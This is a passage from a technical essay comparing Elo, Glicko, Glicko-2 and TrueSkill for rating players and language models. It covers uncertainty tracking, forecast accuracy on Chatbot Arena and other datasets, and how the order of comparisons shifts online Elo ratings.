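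A game against an opponent with an uncertain rating also gives less information, because part of any surprise may be due to an error in the opponent's rating. The factor $g$ accounts for this. Rearranging the formula for $d^2$ shows that, in a game between equally rated players, the effective error variance is about $4s^2 + 1.2\,RD_j^2$, where the first term comes from the luck of the game and the second from the uncertainty in the opponent's rating. The standard deviation of the error is 347 points if the opponent's rating is known exactly, and 519 if the opponent has an RD of 350.

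In Glicko, if a newcomer with an RD of 350 beats an equally rated veteran with an RD of 50, the newcomer gains 175 points and the veteran loses less than 5. In Elo with the same K for every player, the winner would gain as many points as the loser lost. In the worked example, a win over the uncertain player rated 1700 would have added 67 points to the winner's rating, compared with 95 if the 1700 rating had been exact.

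The RDs can also guide the choice of the next comparison. *ChessArena* gives priority to opponents with similar ratings and low RDs, which follows directly from the formula for $d^2$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using TrueSkill's $\sigma$ to find the models that need more data. These aims can conflict. New models most need data, but comparing two of them gives less information about each rating than comparing each with a well-measured opponent would.

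Forecasts use the uncertainty in both sides' ratings. Glickman multiplies the rating gap by $g\big(\sqrt{RD_i^2+RD_j^2}\big)$, an approximation that has held up reasonably well in simulations. With a 200-point lead, the favourite's expected score is 0.76 if both RDs are 30 and 0.68 if both are 250. Szczecinski's single correction factor would shrink the gap equally in both cases.

### What Glicko-2's volatility adds

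In Glicko, every player's strength drifts at the same rate $c$. If a player with a low RD suddenly becomes much stronger, the RD stays low and the rating climbs slowly. Glicko-2 replaces $c$ with a third number for each player, the volatility. Lichess, an online chess site, describes it as the expected fluctuation in a player's rating, high for erratic results and low for consistent ones.

After each rating period, Glicko-2 compares how far results differ from its predictions with the difference that luck and the current RD would explain. If results differ by more than that, the volatility rises, and Glicko-2 adds more variance before updating the rating. As Glickman explains, the rating then changes more than usual and the uncertainty grows, but both settle down once results become consistent. The constant $\tau$ limits how quickly the volatility can change. Calculating the volatility needs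 an iterative solution, as Hua, Chang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling*, whereas Glicko's formulas need only one pass.

Volatility often has little effect on the RD in a single period. A starting volatility of 0.06, the value in R Documentation's *glicko2 {PlayerRatings}*, corresponds to a random step of about 10 points per period, which raises an RD from 50 to 51. Doubling the volatility would raise it only to 54.

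Glickman's later Glicko-Boost acts more abruptly. If a player's score for the month is more than 1.96 standard deviations above expected, the system enlarges the player's RD and rates the month again. In Glickman's example, a player rated 2075 scores 5.5 out of 6 against much higher-rated opponents. The boost raises the player's RD from 120 to 153, which makes the new rating 2330 instead of 2265.

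A frozen model's strength doesn't change, so a surprising run of results comes from luck or from something the rating model leaves out, such as a different mix of prompts or opponents. Extra volatility would only make the frozen model's rating noisier.

### How TrueSkill differs

*TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, models players' performances and derives win probabilities from them. In each game, the performance of a player with skill $s_i$ is normally distributed around $s_i$ with standard deviation $\beta$. The better performance wins, unless the two are within a set margin, in which case the game is a draw. Without draws, player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $\Phi\big((s_i-s_j)/\sqrt{2}\beta\big)$. Elo himself used this normal curve, while Glicko uses a logistic one.

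For a game between two players with no draws, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the winner's update as

$$\mu_i' = \mu_i + \frac{v(t)}{C}\,\sigma_i^2, \qquad \frac{\sigma_i'^2}{\sigma_i^2} = 1-\frac{w(t)}{C^2}\,\sigma_i^2$$

$$C^2 = \sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2+2\beta^2, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{C}, \qquad v(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad w(t) = v(t)^2 + t\,v(t)$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. The loser's mean falls by $\sigma_j^2v(t)/C$. Xbox Live started every player at a mean of 25 with $\sigma = 25/3$ and set $\beta$ to half of that. If two newcomers play, $t$ is zero, $v$ is 0.80 and $w$ is 0.64. The winner rises to 29.2, the loser falls to 20.8, and both players' $\sigma$ drops from 8.33 to 7.19.

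These formulas come from moment matching. After a result, the exact belief about a player's skill is no longer normal, because a win is stronger evidence against low skills than high ones. TrueSkill replaces this lopsided distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and variance. Glicko uses only the slope and curvature at the old rating, which is less accurate when the RD is large.

The normal curve makes TrueSkill react more strongly to huge upsets than Elo or Glicko. Its $v$ is 1.5 when the winner was one unit of $t$ behind and 3.3 when the winner was three units behind, so the mean moves more than twice as far in the larger upset. In Elo and Glicko, the surprise $S-E$ cannot exceed 1, and the same change would raise it only from 0.84 to almost 1. A single mislabelled result could therefore distort ratings more in TrueSkill.

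TrueSkill's variance also depends on who won, and it falls most after an upset. An expected win provides little information, so $w$ is close to zero. Glicko's RD falls by the same amount whoever wins, because $E(1-E)$ is symmetrical. A surprising result can't raise the uncertainty in either system, but adding a volatility parameter makes this possible.

TrueSkill was designed for games with many players, and it can learn about individuals from team results. It models a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances. When a team wins, each member's mean rises in proportion to that member's variance. If one teammate has a $\sigma$ of 8 and another a $\sigma$ of 2, the mean of the first, whose skill is less certain, rises 16 times as much. With three or more teams, the calculation passes messages around a graph of the variables until the approximations stop changing.

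Xbox Live ranked players by $\mu - 3\sigma$, so that newcomers started at zero and only players who were very likely to be good could reach the top. Herbrich and colleagues call this the 1% lower quantile, but for a normal distribution it is closer to 0.1%. A leaderboard built this way reflects the amount of evidence as well as strength, so a model with fewer comparisons would usually rank below an equally strong model with more.

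### Revising past ratings

The methods described so far use filtering, which estimates current strength from the results up to now. Smoothing also uses later results to revise past estimates. If a model loses in January to a newcomer that turns out by June to be the best in the field, smoothing counts the January loss much less heavily against the model.

For one competitor, smoothing is a second pass that runs backwards through the stored beliefs. Write $\tilde\mu$ for a revised rating. Then

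$$\tilde\mu_t = \mu_t + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+c^2}\,(\tilde\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t)$$

Suppose the filter rated a player 1500 with an RD of 60 in January, drift is 30 points a month, and the revised February rating is 1600. The fraction is $3600/4500$, or 0.8, so the January rating becomes 1580. A frozen model doesn't drift, so $c$ is zero, the fraction is 1, and smoothing sets all its past ratings equal to the latest one.

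This backward pass treats each player separately, as Duffield and colleagues explain, so it never revises a January opponent's rating. Whole-History Rating, which Rémi Coulom published in 2008, estimates all players' ratings together. It treats each player's strength on each playing day as an unknown, combines the Bradley-Terry model with a random walk, and searches for the set of rating histories that best explains all the games. With no drift, this is a batch Bradley-Terry fit with a starting belief added.

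TrueSkill Through Time does something similar with TrueSkill's model, passing information forwards and backwards through the games until the estimates settle. Graepel, in *TrueSkill Skill Rating System*, presents it as a generalisation that tracks skill through time. Glickman's Glicko-Boost does this to a small extent, rating each month's games twice and using the opponents' updated ratings the second time. In the tournament example, a player's rating dropped from 2255 to 2051 in the first pass but ended the second at 2075, because the opponents had turned out stronger than their old ratings implied.

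Smoothing suits historical questions. For example, *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (2026) combines it with Glicko's $g$ factor to study men's tennis. Smoothing doesn't give a fair test of forecasts, because a revised January rating already includes the February results it would be tested on.

### How well Elo can imitate a filter

Defenders of Elo can answer that a few rules about K achieve most of this. FIDE's larger K for newcomers is a crude but reasonable substitute for variance. Against evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings, Glicko's equivalent of K for a newcomer is about 116 in the fifth game, 41 in the sixteenth and 22 in the thirtieth. FIDE's K of 40 is too small at first and too large by the thirtieth game, but the K of 20 that follows is close to Glicko's value at that point.

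A constant K can also be exactly what the filter recommends. As games continue, the variance that each result removes comes into balance with the variance that drift adds. For drift of $c$ points per game, the balance is at $\sigma^2 \approx 2sc$, and the filter's step is then $\sigma^2/s = 2c$, the same as the best constant K for a drifting player. Turning this round gives the RD that a constant K implies:

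$$RD \approx \sqrt{sK}$$

This is 42 points at K = 10, 59 at K = 20 and 75 at K = 32. The last figure is larger than the 53 points of noise at K = 32 because it also includes lag. Once every player's RD has settled near this value, constant-K Elo and Glicko make almost the same updates. Ingram notes that Glickman derived Elo as a special case of Glicko by assuming that opponents' strengths are known exactly.

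*Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* describes a shared variance as reasonable in a sports league, where all teams have played about the same number of games at any time, but doubtful in online games, where newcomers meet players with long histories. In its simulation of 20 players, a filter with one shared variance did very well at the start, when all the players' ratings were equally uncertain. After five newcomers replaced existing players, the shared-variance filter adapted more slowly than a filter with a separate variance for each player.

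The table compares a newcomer's typical error under the best of three constant K-factors with its typical error under Glicko without drift. The newcomer is a frozen model whose initial rating is 200 points below its true strength, and the calculation uses the same near-even approximation as before.

| Games played | Best of K = 4, 16 and 32 | Glicko, no drift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 (K = 32) | 75 |
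| 100 | 42 (K = 16) | 34 |
| 1,000 | 19 (K = 4) | 11 |

Glicko has the smaller error in every row, even though the Elo column uses a different K in each row, which favors Elo. Continuing to lower K for as long as a model plays could close most of the gap, but that requires recording the number of games, which is already a rough measure of uncertainty.

A count of games doesn't reflect the uncertainty added by a long break. With $c^2$ at 1,200, an RD of 50 grows to 163 after 20 idle periods, and the step against a known opponent rises from 14 points to 125. A K schedule based on lifetime games would leave the step unchanged. Federations could add a rule for returning players, but how much to adjust for a break is a matter of judgement. ICCF's version of Glicko, for example, lets an idle player's RD grow only to 120, although newcomers start at 250.

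Uneven schedules cause trouble even when nobody is new or takes a break. Suppose two players' strengths both drift by 20 points a month, but one plays once a month and the other 25 times. Their drift per game is 20 points and 4 points, so the best constant K is about 40 for the occasional player and 8 for the busy one. A rule that set K by lifetime games would eventually give them the same K, although their ratings would never be equally certain.

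### What the Bayesian systems approximate

The variance is also an estimate and can be badly wrong. Glicko takes one Newton step from the old rating, and *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* reports that this step is less accurate when the variance is large. The study repeats the step until it converges.

Taking only one Newton step, as Glicko does, can matter a lot in extreme cases. Suppose a newcomer at 1500 with an RD of 350 wins all ten games of a rating period against well-known opponents rated 1500. Glicko moves the newcomer to 1816 and reports an RD of 105. Repeating the Newton step until the rating settles gives about 1962, and the curvature there gives an RD of about 188. Glicko's RD is smaller because it calculates the information in the games as if they had been even, when ten straight wins show that the player is much better than 1500 but not how much better. For a player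 with an RD of 50, the two calculations differ by less than a point.

Glicko also approximates draws, counting each as half a win. Duffield and colleagues object that it therefore never gives proper probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. This matters most in correspondence chess, where nearly all games between top players end in draws. According to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), the correspondence chess federation asked Glickman in 2021 to replace its Elo system, partly because ratings at the top had stagnated. The replacement sets the chance of a draw at 60% between two players rated 1500 and 80% between two rated 2500.

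The assumed drift, $c$, is also a guess. If it is too small, the RD will understate the error for players whose strength changes quickly. Hua and colleagues let the drift vary between players and over time, and set a lower limit on the variance so that no rating becomes too slow to change.

Almost all these systems also treat the errors in players' ratings as independent, though strictly speaking they are correlated. When A plays B, the result is evidence only about the gap between them, so if B later proves stronger than expected, A probably is too. A full Kalman filter would store a covariance for every pair of players. That is feasible for a league of 20 teams but not for millions of players, so Glicko and TrueSkill store only the individual variances. As a result, the computation needed to process a game doesn't depend on how many players there are.

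Ignoring covariances makes little difference when everyone plays everyone. In a 20-player simulation with random pairings in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, the filters with and without covariances performed almost identically. It can matter a lot when a group is isolated. Suppose ten new models, each with an RD of 350, play only one another. Their games provide evidence about the gaps within the group but not about how the group as a whole compares with other models. After 100 even games each, Glicko would report an RD of about 36 for every model, even though the group's average remains uncertain by $350/\sqrt{10}$, or about 111 points, however long they play.

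## Whether tracking uncertainty improves predictions

The calculations that favour Glicko over Elo assume that results follow Glicko's model. Real results may not, so a fairer test is to have each system forecast real games before they happen and compare the log losses. The Bayesian systems forecast noticeably better than Elo on busy chess and Go servers, but the difference is almost zero on the largest set of language model votes.

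### Forecasts on eight datasets

Tang and colleagues tested Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill on eight datasets, predicting each result from the earlier ones. The data include 11.6 million chess games played on Lichess in 2014, 12.9 million games from an online Go server, and 1,493,621 Chatbot Arena battles among 129 language models. They also include games of Renju, a five-in-a-row board game, and Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of card deck.

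A coin flip scores 0.693. The last two columns compare Glicko's and TrueSkill's improvements on that score with Elo's, so +100% would mean an improvement twice as large as Elo's.

| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Glicko's gain | TrueSkill's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | +2% | −1% |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | +14% | +25% |
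| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | +8% | +15% |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | +1% | +5% |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 | −7% | +5% |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 | +2% | −9% |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | −18% | −13% |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | +15% | +12% |

Glicko predicts better than Elo on six datasets, and TrueSkill predicts better than Elo on five. Elo beats both only on Scrabble. It also beats Glicko on Renju, and TrueSkill on StarCraft and the arena. The Hearthstone percentages look large only because Elo hardly improves on a coin flip there.

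We can also express these differences in rating points. Near even odds, an error of $\varepsilon$ in a forecast's log-odds raises the average log loss by about $\varepsilon^2/8$. TrueSkill's lead of 0.0122 on Go therefore equals the loss from adding a random error of about 54 points to every rating gap. Glicko's lead of 0.0005 on the arena corresponds to about 11 points.

Storing a variance doesn't explain all of the gain on Go and chess. TrueSkill and Glicko both store one, yet TrueSkill's lead over Glicko on these datasets is nearly as large as Glicko's lead over Elo. TrueSkill differs from Glicko in using a normal curve and a different approximation, and either could contribute to its lead.

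The Elo in this test is also better than the one most rankings would use. Its step was not constant but followed the schedule

$$\eta_t = \sqrt{\frac{aN}{t+b}}$$

where $N$ is the number of players, $t$ counts all games so far, and Tang and colleagues tuned $a$ and $b$ for each dataset. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, the equivalent K on the arena would fall from about 16 after 15,000 battles to 1.6 at the end. This Elo keeps no record of how uncertain each model's rating is, but its steps shrink as evidence accumulates. Glicko had a choice of three starting RDs (35, 100 and 350), and neither Glicko nor TrueSkill widened its variances over time, which suits frozen models but not improving players.

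So the arena result doesn't show that a constant K is harmless. When ratings have converged, the gap between two of them has an error variance of $sK$, which adds about $K/(8s)$ to the log loss. That is 0.003 at K = 4, 0.012 at K = 16 and 0.023 at K = 32. Szczecinski's simulation fits this estimate. Its log loss rose from 0.59 at K = 20 to 0.62 at K = 60, and the formula predicts a rise of 0.029. On the arena, Elo's log loss is only 0.032 lower than a coin flip's, so K = 32 would cancel most of that improvement. If a third of votes were ties, the ratings would be less noisy and the added loss would be about a third smaller, but still nearly half of the improvement.

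### Newcomers barely affect the average

A stored variance should help most when a model is new, but an average over 1.49 million battles gives that period very little weight. If each of the 129 models entered the arena 200 points away from its true strength and K stayed at 4, the starting error would add about 0.10 to the log loss per battle over a model's first 100 battles. That is three times Elo's improvement over a coin flip, and it would matter to anyone using the ranking in a model's first week. But the starting errors of all 129 models together would raise the overall average by only 0.0012, or by 0.0003 at K = 16.

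Even an ideal method loses some accuracy while it learns the strengths. After $n$ evenly matched battles, the error in the best possible estimate still adds about $1/(2n)$ to the log loss of the next forecast, for a total of about 5 over 23,000 battles. Spread over the arena, this is 0.0004 per battle, about equal to Glicko's lead over Elo.

Players on the Go server average only 60 games each, so early games make up a much larger share of the total. This probably explains part of the Bayesian systems' lead there, but it can't explain all of it, because Renju and StarCraft players average even fewer games and the results on those datasets are mixed.

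A better test for new models would score each model's first 50 or 100 battles separately, using settings chosen on other models. Overall log loss is the right measure for forecasting a typical arena battle, but it is little help in deciding whether to trust the rating of a model released last week.

### Why Elo predicts well when its model is wrong

Tang and colleagues mainly wanted to know why Elo does so well on data that violate the Bradley-Terry model. They tested that model by adding extra inputs, which were usually ratings fitted to a separate, random half of the data. For the arena, they instead added two numbers per AI model whose products can represent cycles.

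A second version of the test replaced the extra inputs with each model's current Elo rating, to account for matchmaking that depends on past results. This test rejected a fixed Bradley-Terry model on the arena with a p-value below $10^{-10}$, much stronger evidence than the first test's 0.001. But current ratings can improve predictions because strengths drift or the mix of users changes, not only because the Bradley-Terry curve is wrong.

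The size of the improvement matters more than the p-value. The test statistic is twice the total reduction in log loss. For the arena, it is 872 at the smaller of two step sizes, which works out to a reduction of about 0.0003 per battle. The same calculation for Hearthstone gives 0.56 per game, which is implausible because no method achieves a log loss below 0.68 on that data. The order of those games may have leaked information, so the arena figure also warrants some caution.

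To explain why Elo still predicts well, Tang and colleagues treat it as online gradient descent and use a quantity called regret. Regret is Elo's total log loss minus the total loss of the best fixed set of ratings, chosen after seeing every result. The argument needs no assumption about how the results arise. Let $\theta_t$ be the ratings before game $t$, $\theta^*$ any fixed set of ratings, and $g_t$ the slope of the log loss. An Elo update with step $\eta$ changes the squared distance to $\theta^*$ as follows:

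$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2 = \|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2 - 2\eta\,g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

The log loss is convex, so $g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)$ is at least as large as the loss at $\theta_t$ minus the loss at $\theta^*$. The squared slope $\|g_t\|^2$ is at most 2, because one game moves two ratings by at most one step each. Adding up over $T$ games gives

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{\|\theta_1-\theta^*\|^2}{2\eta} + \eta T$$

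After dividing by $T$, the first term shrinks toward zero as games accumulate, but with a constant step the second term stays at $\eta$ per game however many games there are. With steps that shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{N/t}$, the average regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$, which goes to zero as the number of games per player grows.

The bound is too loose to explain the observed scores. Tang and colleagues assume that ratings stay within 5 units of log-odds of zero, or about 870 points, which makes the constant about 21. On the arena, the bound then allows an average regret of 0.20, six times Elo's improvement over a coin flip. For chess it allows 2.7, which is more than the coin flip's entire loss. A forecaster who always said 50% would easily satisfy both bounds. The bound does correctly imply that more games per player should bring Elo closer to the best fixed ratings.

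The regret bound also doesn't guarantee that Elo will track changes in a model's strength. Suppose a hosted model wins 64% of its battles against a steady opponent, then the company changes it and it wins 36% of an equal number of battles. The best fixed ratings predict 50% throughout and have a log loss of 0.693, while ratings that followed the change would have a log loss of 0.653. Elo ratings with a log loss of 0.693 would have zero regret despite missing the change completely. The bound relies on a shrinking step size, which also makes late changes harder to track.

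### Sparse and dense data

The loss of the best fixed ratings includes luck and any error in the Bradley-Terry model. A richer model can reduce that error, but it has more parameters to estimate, which increases regret. Tang and colleagues compared Elo with Elo2k, which gives each player a list of numbers instead of one, and with a method that estimates a separate win rate for every pair of players.

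In simulations of 100,000 games that did not follow the Bradley-Terry model, Elo predicted well with 1,000 players, who averaged 200 games each. With 100 players, who averaged 2,000 games each, the richer methods could predict better than Elo. When players' strengths changed and they faced others of similar rank, Elo still performed reasonably well, but Elo2k got much worse. The pattern was similar in real data, where the richer methods typically did poorly until the dataset had about 1,000 games per player.

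The arena has far more data than that, yet Elo2k scored 0.6611 there, slightly worse than Elo. Even with hindsight, the best Elo2k fit was hardly better than the best Bradley-Terry fit, so Elo2k had little to gain. On Hearthstone, where some decks beat others in ways a single rating can't capture, Elo2k scored 0.6847 and improved on a coin flip two and a half times as much as Elo did.

This account gives a persuasive explanation of why a single rating often beats a more complicated description of strength, but it doesn't settle whether to store a variance beside that rating. Tang and colleagues found that Elo often beats "more complex" systems, by which they mean Elo2k and the pairwise method. They group Glicko and TrueSkill with Elo as "Elo-like".

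### Tennis, football and chess

Duffield and colleagues tuned several systems on three years of results and tested them on the following year's. Their version of Elo uses a constant K, which they chose by grid search. The extended Kalman filter stores a variance, as Glicko does, but unlike Glicko it can also forecast draws.

| Sport | Draws | Elo, training | Kalman, training | Elo, test | Kalman, test |
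|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's tennis | 0% | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.636 | 0.635 |
| Premier League football | 22% | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| Chess | 65% | 0.802 | 0.801 | 1.001 | 0.972 |

Football and chess have three outcomes, so assigning each a probability of one third gives a loss of 1.099. The Kalman filter's improvement over this baseline is 6% larger than Elo's in football and 30% larger in chess. Glicko has no results for these two sports because it doesn't give a proper probability for a draw. In tennis, Glicko's test loss is 0.636, the same as Elo's.

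Duffield and colleagues conclude that the model-based methods "significantly outperform" Elo and Glicko in these sports. The tennis results don't support this, and tennis is the cleanest comparison because it has no draws to model. Its results fit the theory that a well-chosen constant K should nearly match Glicko when most players compete regularly. The football lead of 0.008 is also uncertain, because a league season has 380 matches. If two forecasts typically differ by 10% in the probability they give to the actual result, the standard error of the lead over a season is about 0.005.

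It would be easy to blame the chess result on Elo's neglect of draws, but Duffield and colleagues gave Elo a draw model too. It makes the probability of a draw proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa}{10^{z}+10^{-z}+\kappa}$$

where $z$ is the rating gap and $\kappa$ sets how common draws are. The Kalman filter uses a margin around equality instead. The two curves are similar. If both give a 65% chance of a draw between equals, then at an expected score of 0.64 they give 58% and 57%, and at 0.80 they give 37% and 35%. The choice of curve alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 0.029.

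The variance may not explain it either. Every player starts the training years with the same rating, so a stored variance should help most in those years, but the two methods differ there by only 0.001. Something also seems to have changed in the test year, perhaps because draws became less common. A constant forecast of 65% for a draw and 17.5% for each player would score 0.89 if those were the true frequencies, and every method did worse than that on the test data. When evenly rated players have uncertain ratings, the Kalman filter predicts fewer draws between them because one may be much stronger, so a drop in draws could have helped it partly by accident. Separating the two effects would require running the same draw model with and without individual variances.

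Other modelling choices can matter more than storing a variance. In football, modelling goals scored instead of wins, draws and losses lowered the Kalman filter's test loss from 0.965 to 0.954, a larger gain than switching from Elo to the Kalman filter. Storing a variance can also make predictions worse if the parameters are poorly chosen. In tennis, TrueSkill2, a later version of TrueSkill, had a test loss of 0.668, improving on a coin flip by less than half as much as Elo did. The researchers suspect that their parameter search missed the best values.

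### A variance that shrinks too far

Ingram (2021) also found that Glicko predicted men's tennis no better than standard Elo. A version of Glicko with constant variance did slightly better than the original. Hua and colleagues replied with a method that updates each player's variance after every match, using the curvature of the log-likelihood (the Laplace approximation). They tuned it on 20,437 men's matches from 2010 to 2017 and tested it on 5,100 from 2018 and 2019.

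| Variance | Correct predictions | Training log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 63.38% | 0.5958 |
| Shrinks without limit | 61.99% | 0.6006 |
| Shrinks to a floor of 80 points | 63.50% | 0.5955 |
| Shrinks slowly to the same floor | 63.87% | 0.5950 |

Letting the variance shrink without limit gave worse predictions than ignoring it, because the updates became too small to keep up with changes in tennis players' skill. A player who starts with a standard deviation of 200 points is down to about 50 after 50 matches and 30 after 150, when the updates are equivalent to using Elo with a K of only 4.5.

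The best version correctly predicted about 25 more of the 5,100 matches than the constant variance did. Hua and colleagues report that the variance update improved accuracy significantly and helped for a majority of new players. But once they let each player have different strengths on clay, grass and hard courts, the update no longer improved accuracy significantly. Accounting for court surface alone added about 58 correct predictions. *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (2019) likewise reports that its model had a lower log loss than Elo and Glicko on the 2018 men's season, particularly when it included the surface.

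Hua and colleagues' best settings are close to a simple K schedule. The standard deviation starts at 110 points and falls to 80 over roughly 50 matches, so the step falls from about 60 to 33. FIDE similarly halves a newcomer's K from 40 to 20 after 30 games. The reply supports larger steps for newcomers, but it doesn't show that tracking each player's uncertainty is much better than counting their matches.

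### Direct tests on language models

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison for AI. It tested Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online version of Bradley-Terry on three Chatbot Arena datasets: 106,000 battles among 55 text models, 24,000 among 13 search agents and 30,000 among 17 vision models. Each dataset averages 3,500 to 3,900 battles per model. Each system predicted a win, a loss or a draw before receiving the vote. The researchers used the first 5% of battles to choose how small a gap should count as a predicted draw, and scored the predictions on the rest.

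| System | Stores a variance | Search: all results | Search: wins and losses | Vision: all results | Vision: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | No | 43.94% | 60.67% | 42.80% | 65.57% |
| Online Bradley-Terry | No | 46.28% | 64.61% | 46.96% | 69.53% |
| Glicko-2 | Yes | 46.95% | 65.34% | 46.88% | 69.61% |
| TrueSkill | Yes | 46.86% | 64.69% | 47.17% | 69.95% |

Over all three datasets, Elo trailed the other systems by a median of 3.6 percentage points. That looks like strong evidence for tracking uncertainty until one notices that online Bradley-Terry doesn't track it either. Its update for a win or loss is Elo's, in different units. For a draw it applies a win and a loss together, which moves the rating by

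$$\eta(1-E)+\eta(0-E) = 2\eta\left(\tfrac12-E\right)$$

or twice as far as Elo would with the same step. The two systems therefore differ only in their step size and in the weight they give to draws. Elo's poor result is most likely due to a badly chosen K, which the paper doesn't report.

Compared with online Bradley-Terry, Glicko-2 was 0.67 points more accurate on all search results and 0.08 points less accurate on vision. TrueSkill was more accurate on both, by 0.58 points on search and 0.21 on vision. This suggests that storing a variance helps only a little at best, although accuracy can miss improvements in the predicted probabilities. For example, shrinking an overconfident forecast from 76% to 68% leaves the same model as the favourite, so accuracy on wins and losses stays the same.

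The paper is about draws. Skipping rating updates for draws raised Elo's accuracy by 3.0% in relative terms, compared with 1.1% for online Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The researchers suggest that Elo benefited most because it doesn't model uncertainty, but online Bradley-Terry doesn't either, and it gained much less.

Other AI projects have chosen a Bayesian system for different reasons. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), which ranks models by having them debate exam questions, prefers TrueSkill because established ratings hardly move when a new model joins. Under Bradley-Terry, adding one model moved DeepSeek V3's rating from 1963 to 1981. But predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so this 18-point shift doesn't affect them if the other models' ratings moved by the same amount. Small rating updates would also keep established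 ratings stable, even without tracking uncertainty.

*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta et al., 2026) used Glicko-2 to rate language models that play chess. Each model played 600 games, 100 against each of six levels of the chess program Stockfish, whose ratings were set in advance. Glicko-2 is attractive here because it provides a 95% interval. If the games were evenly matched and the model's strength fixed, the Glicko-2 rating would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with 42 for the latest Elo rating at K = 20. A batch fit to the same 600 games would be about as precise as Glicko-2.

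Individual variances should matter even less when every model takes the same test. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill to models that all answer the same questions. A model wins a comparison if it is right and the other is wrong. All models gain comparisons at the same rate, so a single step size that shrinks over time could work almost as well as individual variances. Glicko's RD would also tend to be too small, because Glicko counts a model's one answer to a question as separate evidence in each of its comparisons.

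In theory, tracking uncertainty should improve predictions most when a new model has a few dozen votes and the other models in the arena are well measured. No published test seems to compare Elo's and Glicko's forecasts for language models at that stage.

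## Why the order of comparisons changes a fixed model's Elo rating

Online Elo gives recent results more weight than old ones. This suits players whose strength changes, but a frozen model is as strong in its first comparison as in its last, so there is no reason to give the last one more weight. Often the comparisons also have no natural order. A judge model can grade thousands of pairs in parallel, and the order of the results in the file may depend only on which request finished first, but that order still changes the online Elo ratings.

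### The same ten results in three orders

Suppose models A and B both start at 1500, meet ten times and win five comparisons each, with K = 32.

| Order of A's results | A's final rating | B's final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Five wins, then five losses | 1474.9 | 1525.1 |
| Wins and losses alternating, a win first | 1494.8 | 1505.2 |
| Five losses, then five wins | 1525.1 | 1474.9 |

A batch fit gives the two models equal ratings in all three cases. Online Elo can put either model 50 points ahead, depending on the order. In the first row, A gains 16 points from its first win but only 11 from its fifth, because by then it is the favourite. It then loses 22 points in its first defeat.

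Each new game also reduces the effect of earlier ones. Against known opponents of similar strength, the reduction is a fraction $K/(4s)$ per game, the same fraction by which a starting error fades. A result from 50 games ago has about a tenth of the effect of the latest result at K = 32, and about three quarters at K = 4. A small K therefore makes order matter less, but the rating converges more slowly.

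For a converged rating, most of the standing variance of $sK/2$ comes from order. Luck in the results would leave a variance of about $4s^2/N$ after $N$ even games however they were arranged, so reshuffling accounts for roughly

$$V_{\text{order}} \approx \frac{sK}{2} - \frac{4s^2}{N}$$

After 3,000 games at K = 32, a fixed model's Elo rating has a standard deviation of about 53 points. Reshuffling the same 3,000 results would alone produce a standard deviation of 52 points.

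The effect can be larger if the order follows a pattern. Suppose a benchmark has 200 coding questions and 200 writing questions, and A beats B on 60% of the coding questions but only 40% of the writing questions, so they are level overall. Online Elo at K = 32 finishes with A about 70 points behind on average if the writing questions come last, and about 70 points ahead if the coding questions come last. The first 200 games have almost no influence on the final ratings because the 200 later games outweigh them.

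Order would hardly matter if the step shrank at the right rate. An update with step $K_n$ multiplies the effect of all earlier results by $1-K_n/(4s)$. With $K_n = 4s/(n+1)$, this reduction exactly offsets the larger early steps, so after $n$ results each one has the same weight, $4s/(n+1)$. Glicko without drift nearly follows this schedule when a model faces well-measured opponents of similar strength. If the step shrinks faster, as in *LigBench*, each new result eventually counts for less than the one before, and early comparisons dominate the final score, the opposite of what happens with a constant step.

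### What *Elo Uncovered* tested

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined how the order of comparisons affects Elo ratings, at a time when online Elo was a common way to rank language models. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models that both started at 1400, with A's chance of winning set at 0.51, 0.55 or 0.6. They calculated Elo ratings from the results in one order, then reshuffled the same results up to 10,000 times and averaged the ratings.

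When model A had a 0.6 chance of winning each comparison, the ratings were stable and A stayed ahead. When the chance was near 0.5, the two models' ratings kept crossing if the researchers used only one order of comparisons, but the averages settled after about 100 reshuffles. The study also varied K from 1 to 64 and found that larger values made the ranking of closely matched models less reliable when only one order was used.

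The variance formula can be used to roughly estimate how often a single order of comparisons would rank the weaker model above the stronger one. The gap between two converged ratings has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{sK}$, which is 13 points at K = 1, 53 at K = 16 and 105 at K = 64.

| A's chance of winning | A's true lead (points) | B ranked first, K = 1 | B ranked first, K = 16 | B ranked first, K = 64 |
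|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 70 | under 1% | 9% | 25% |
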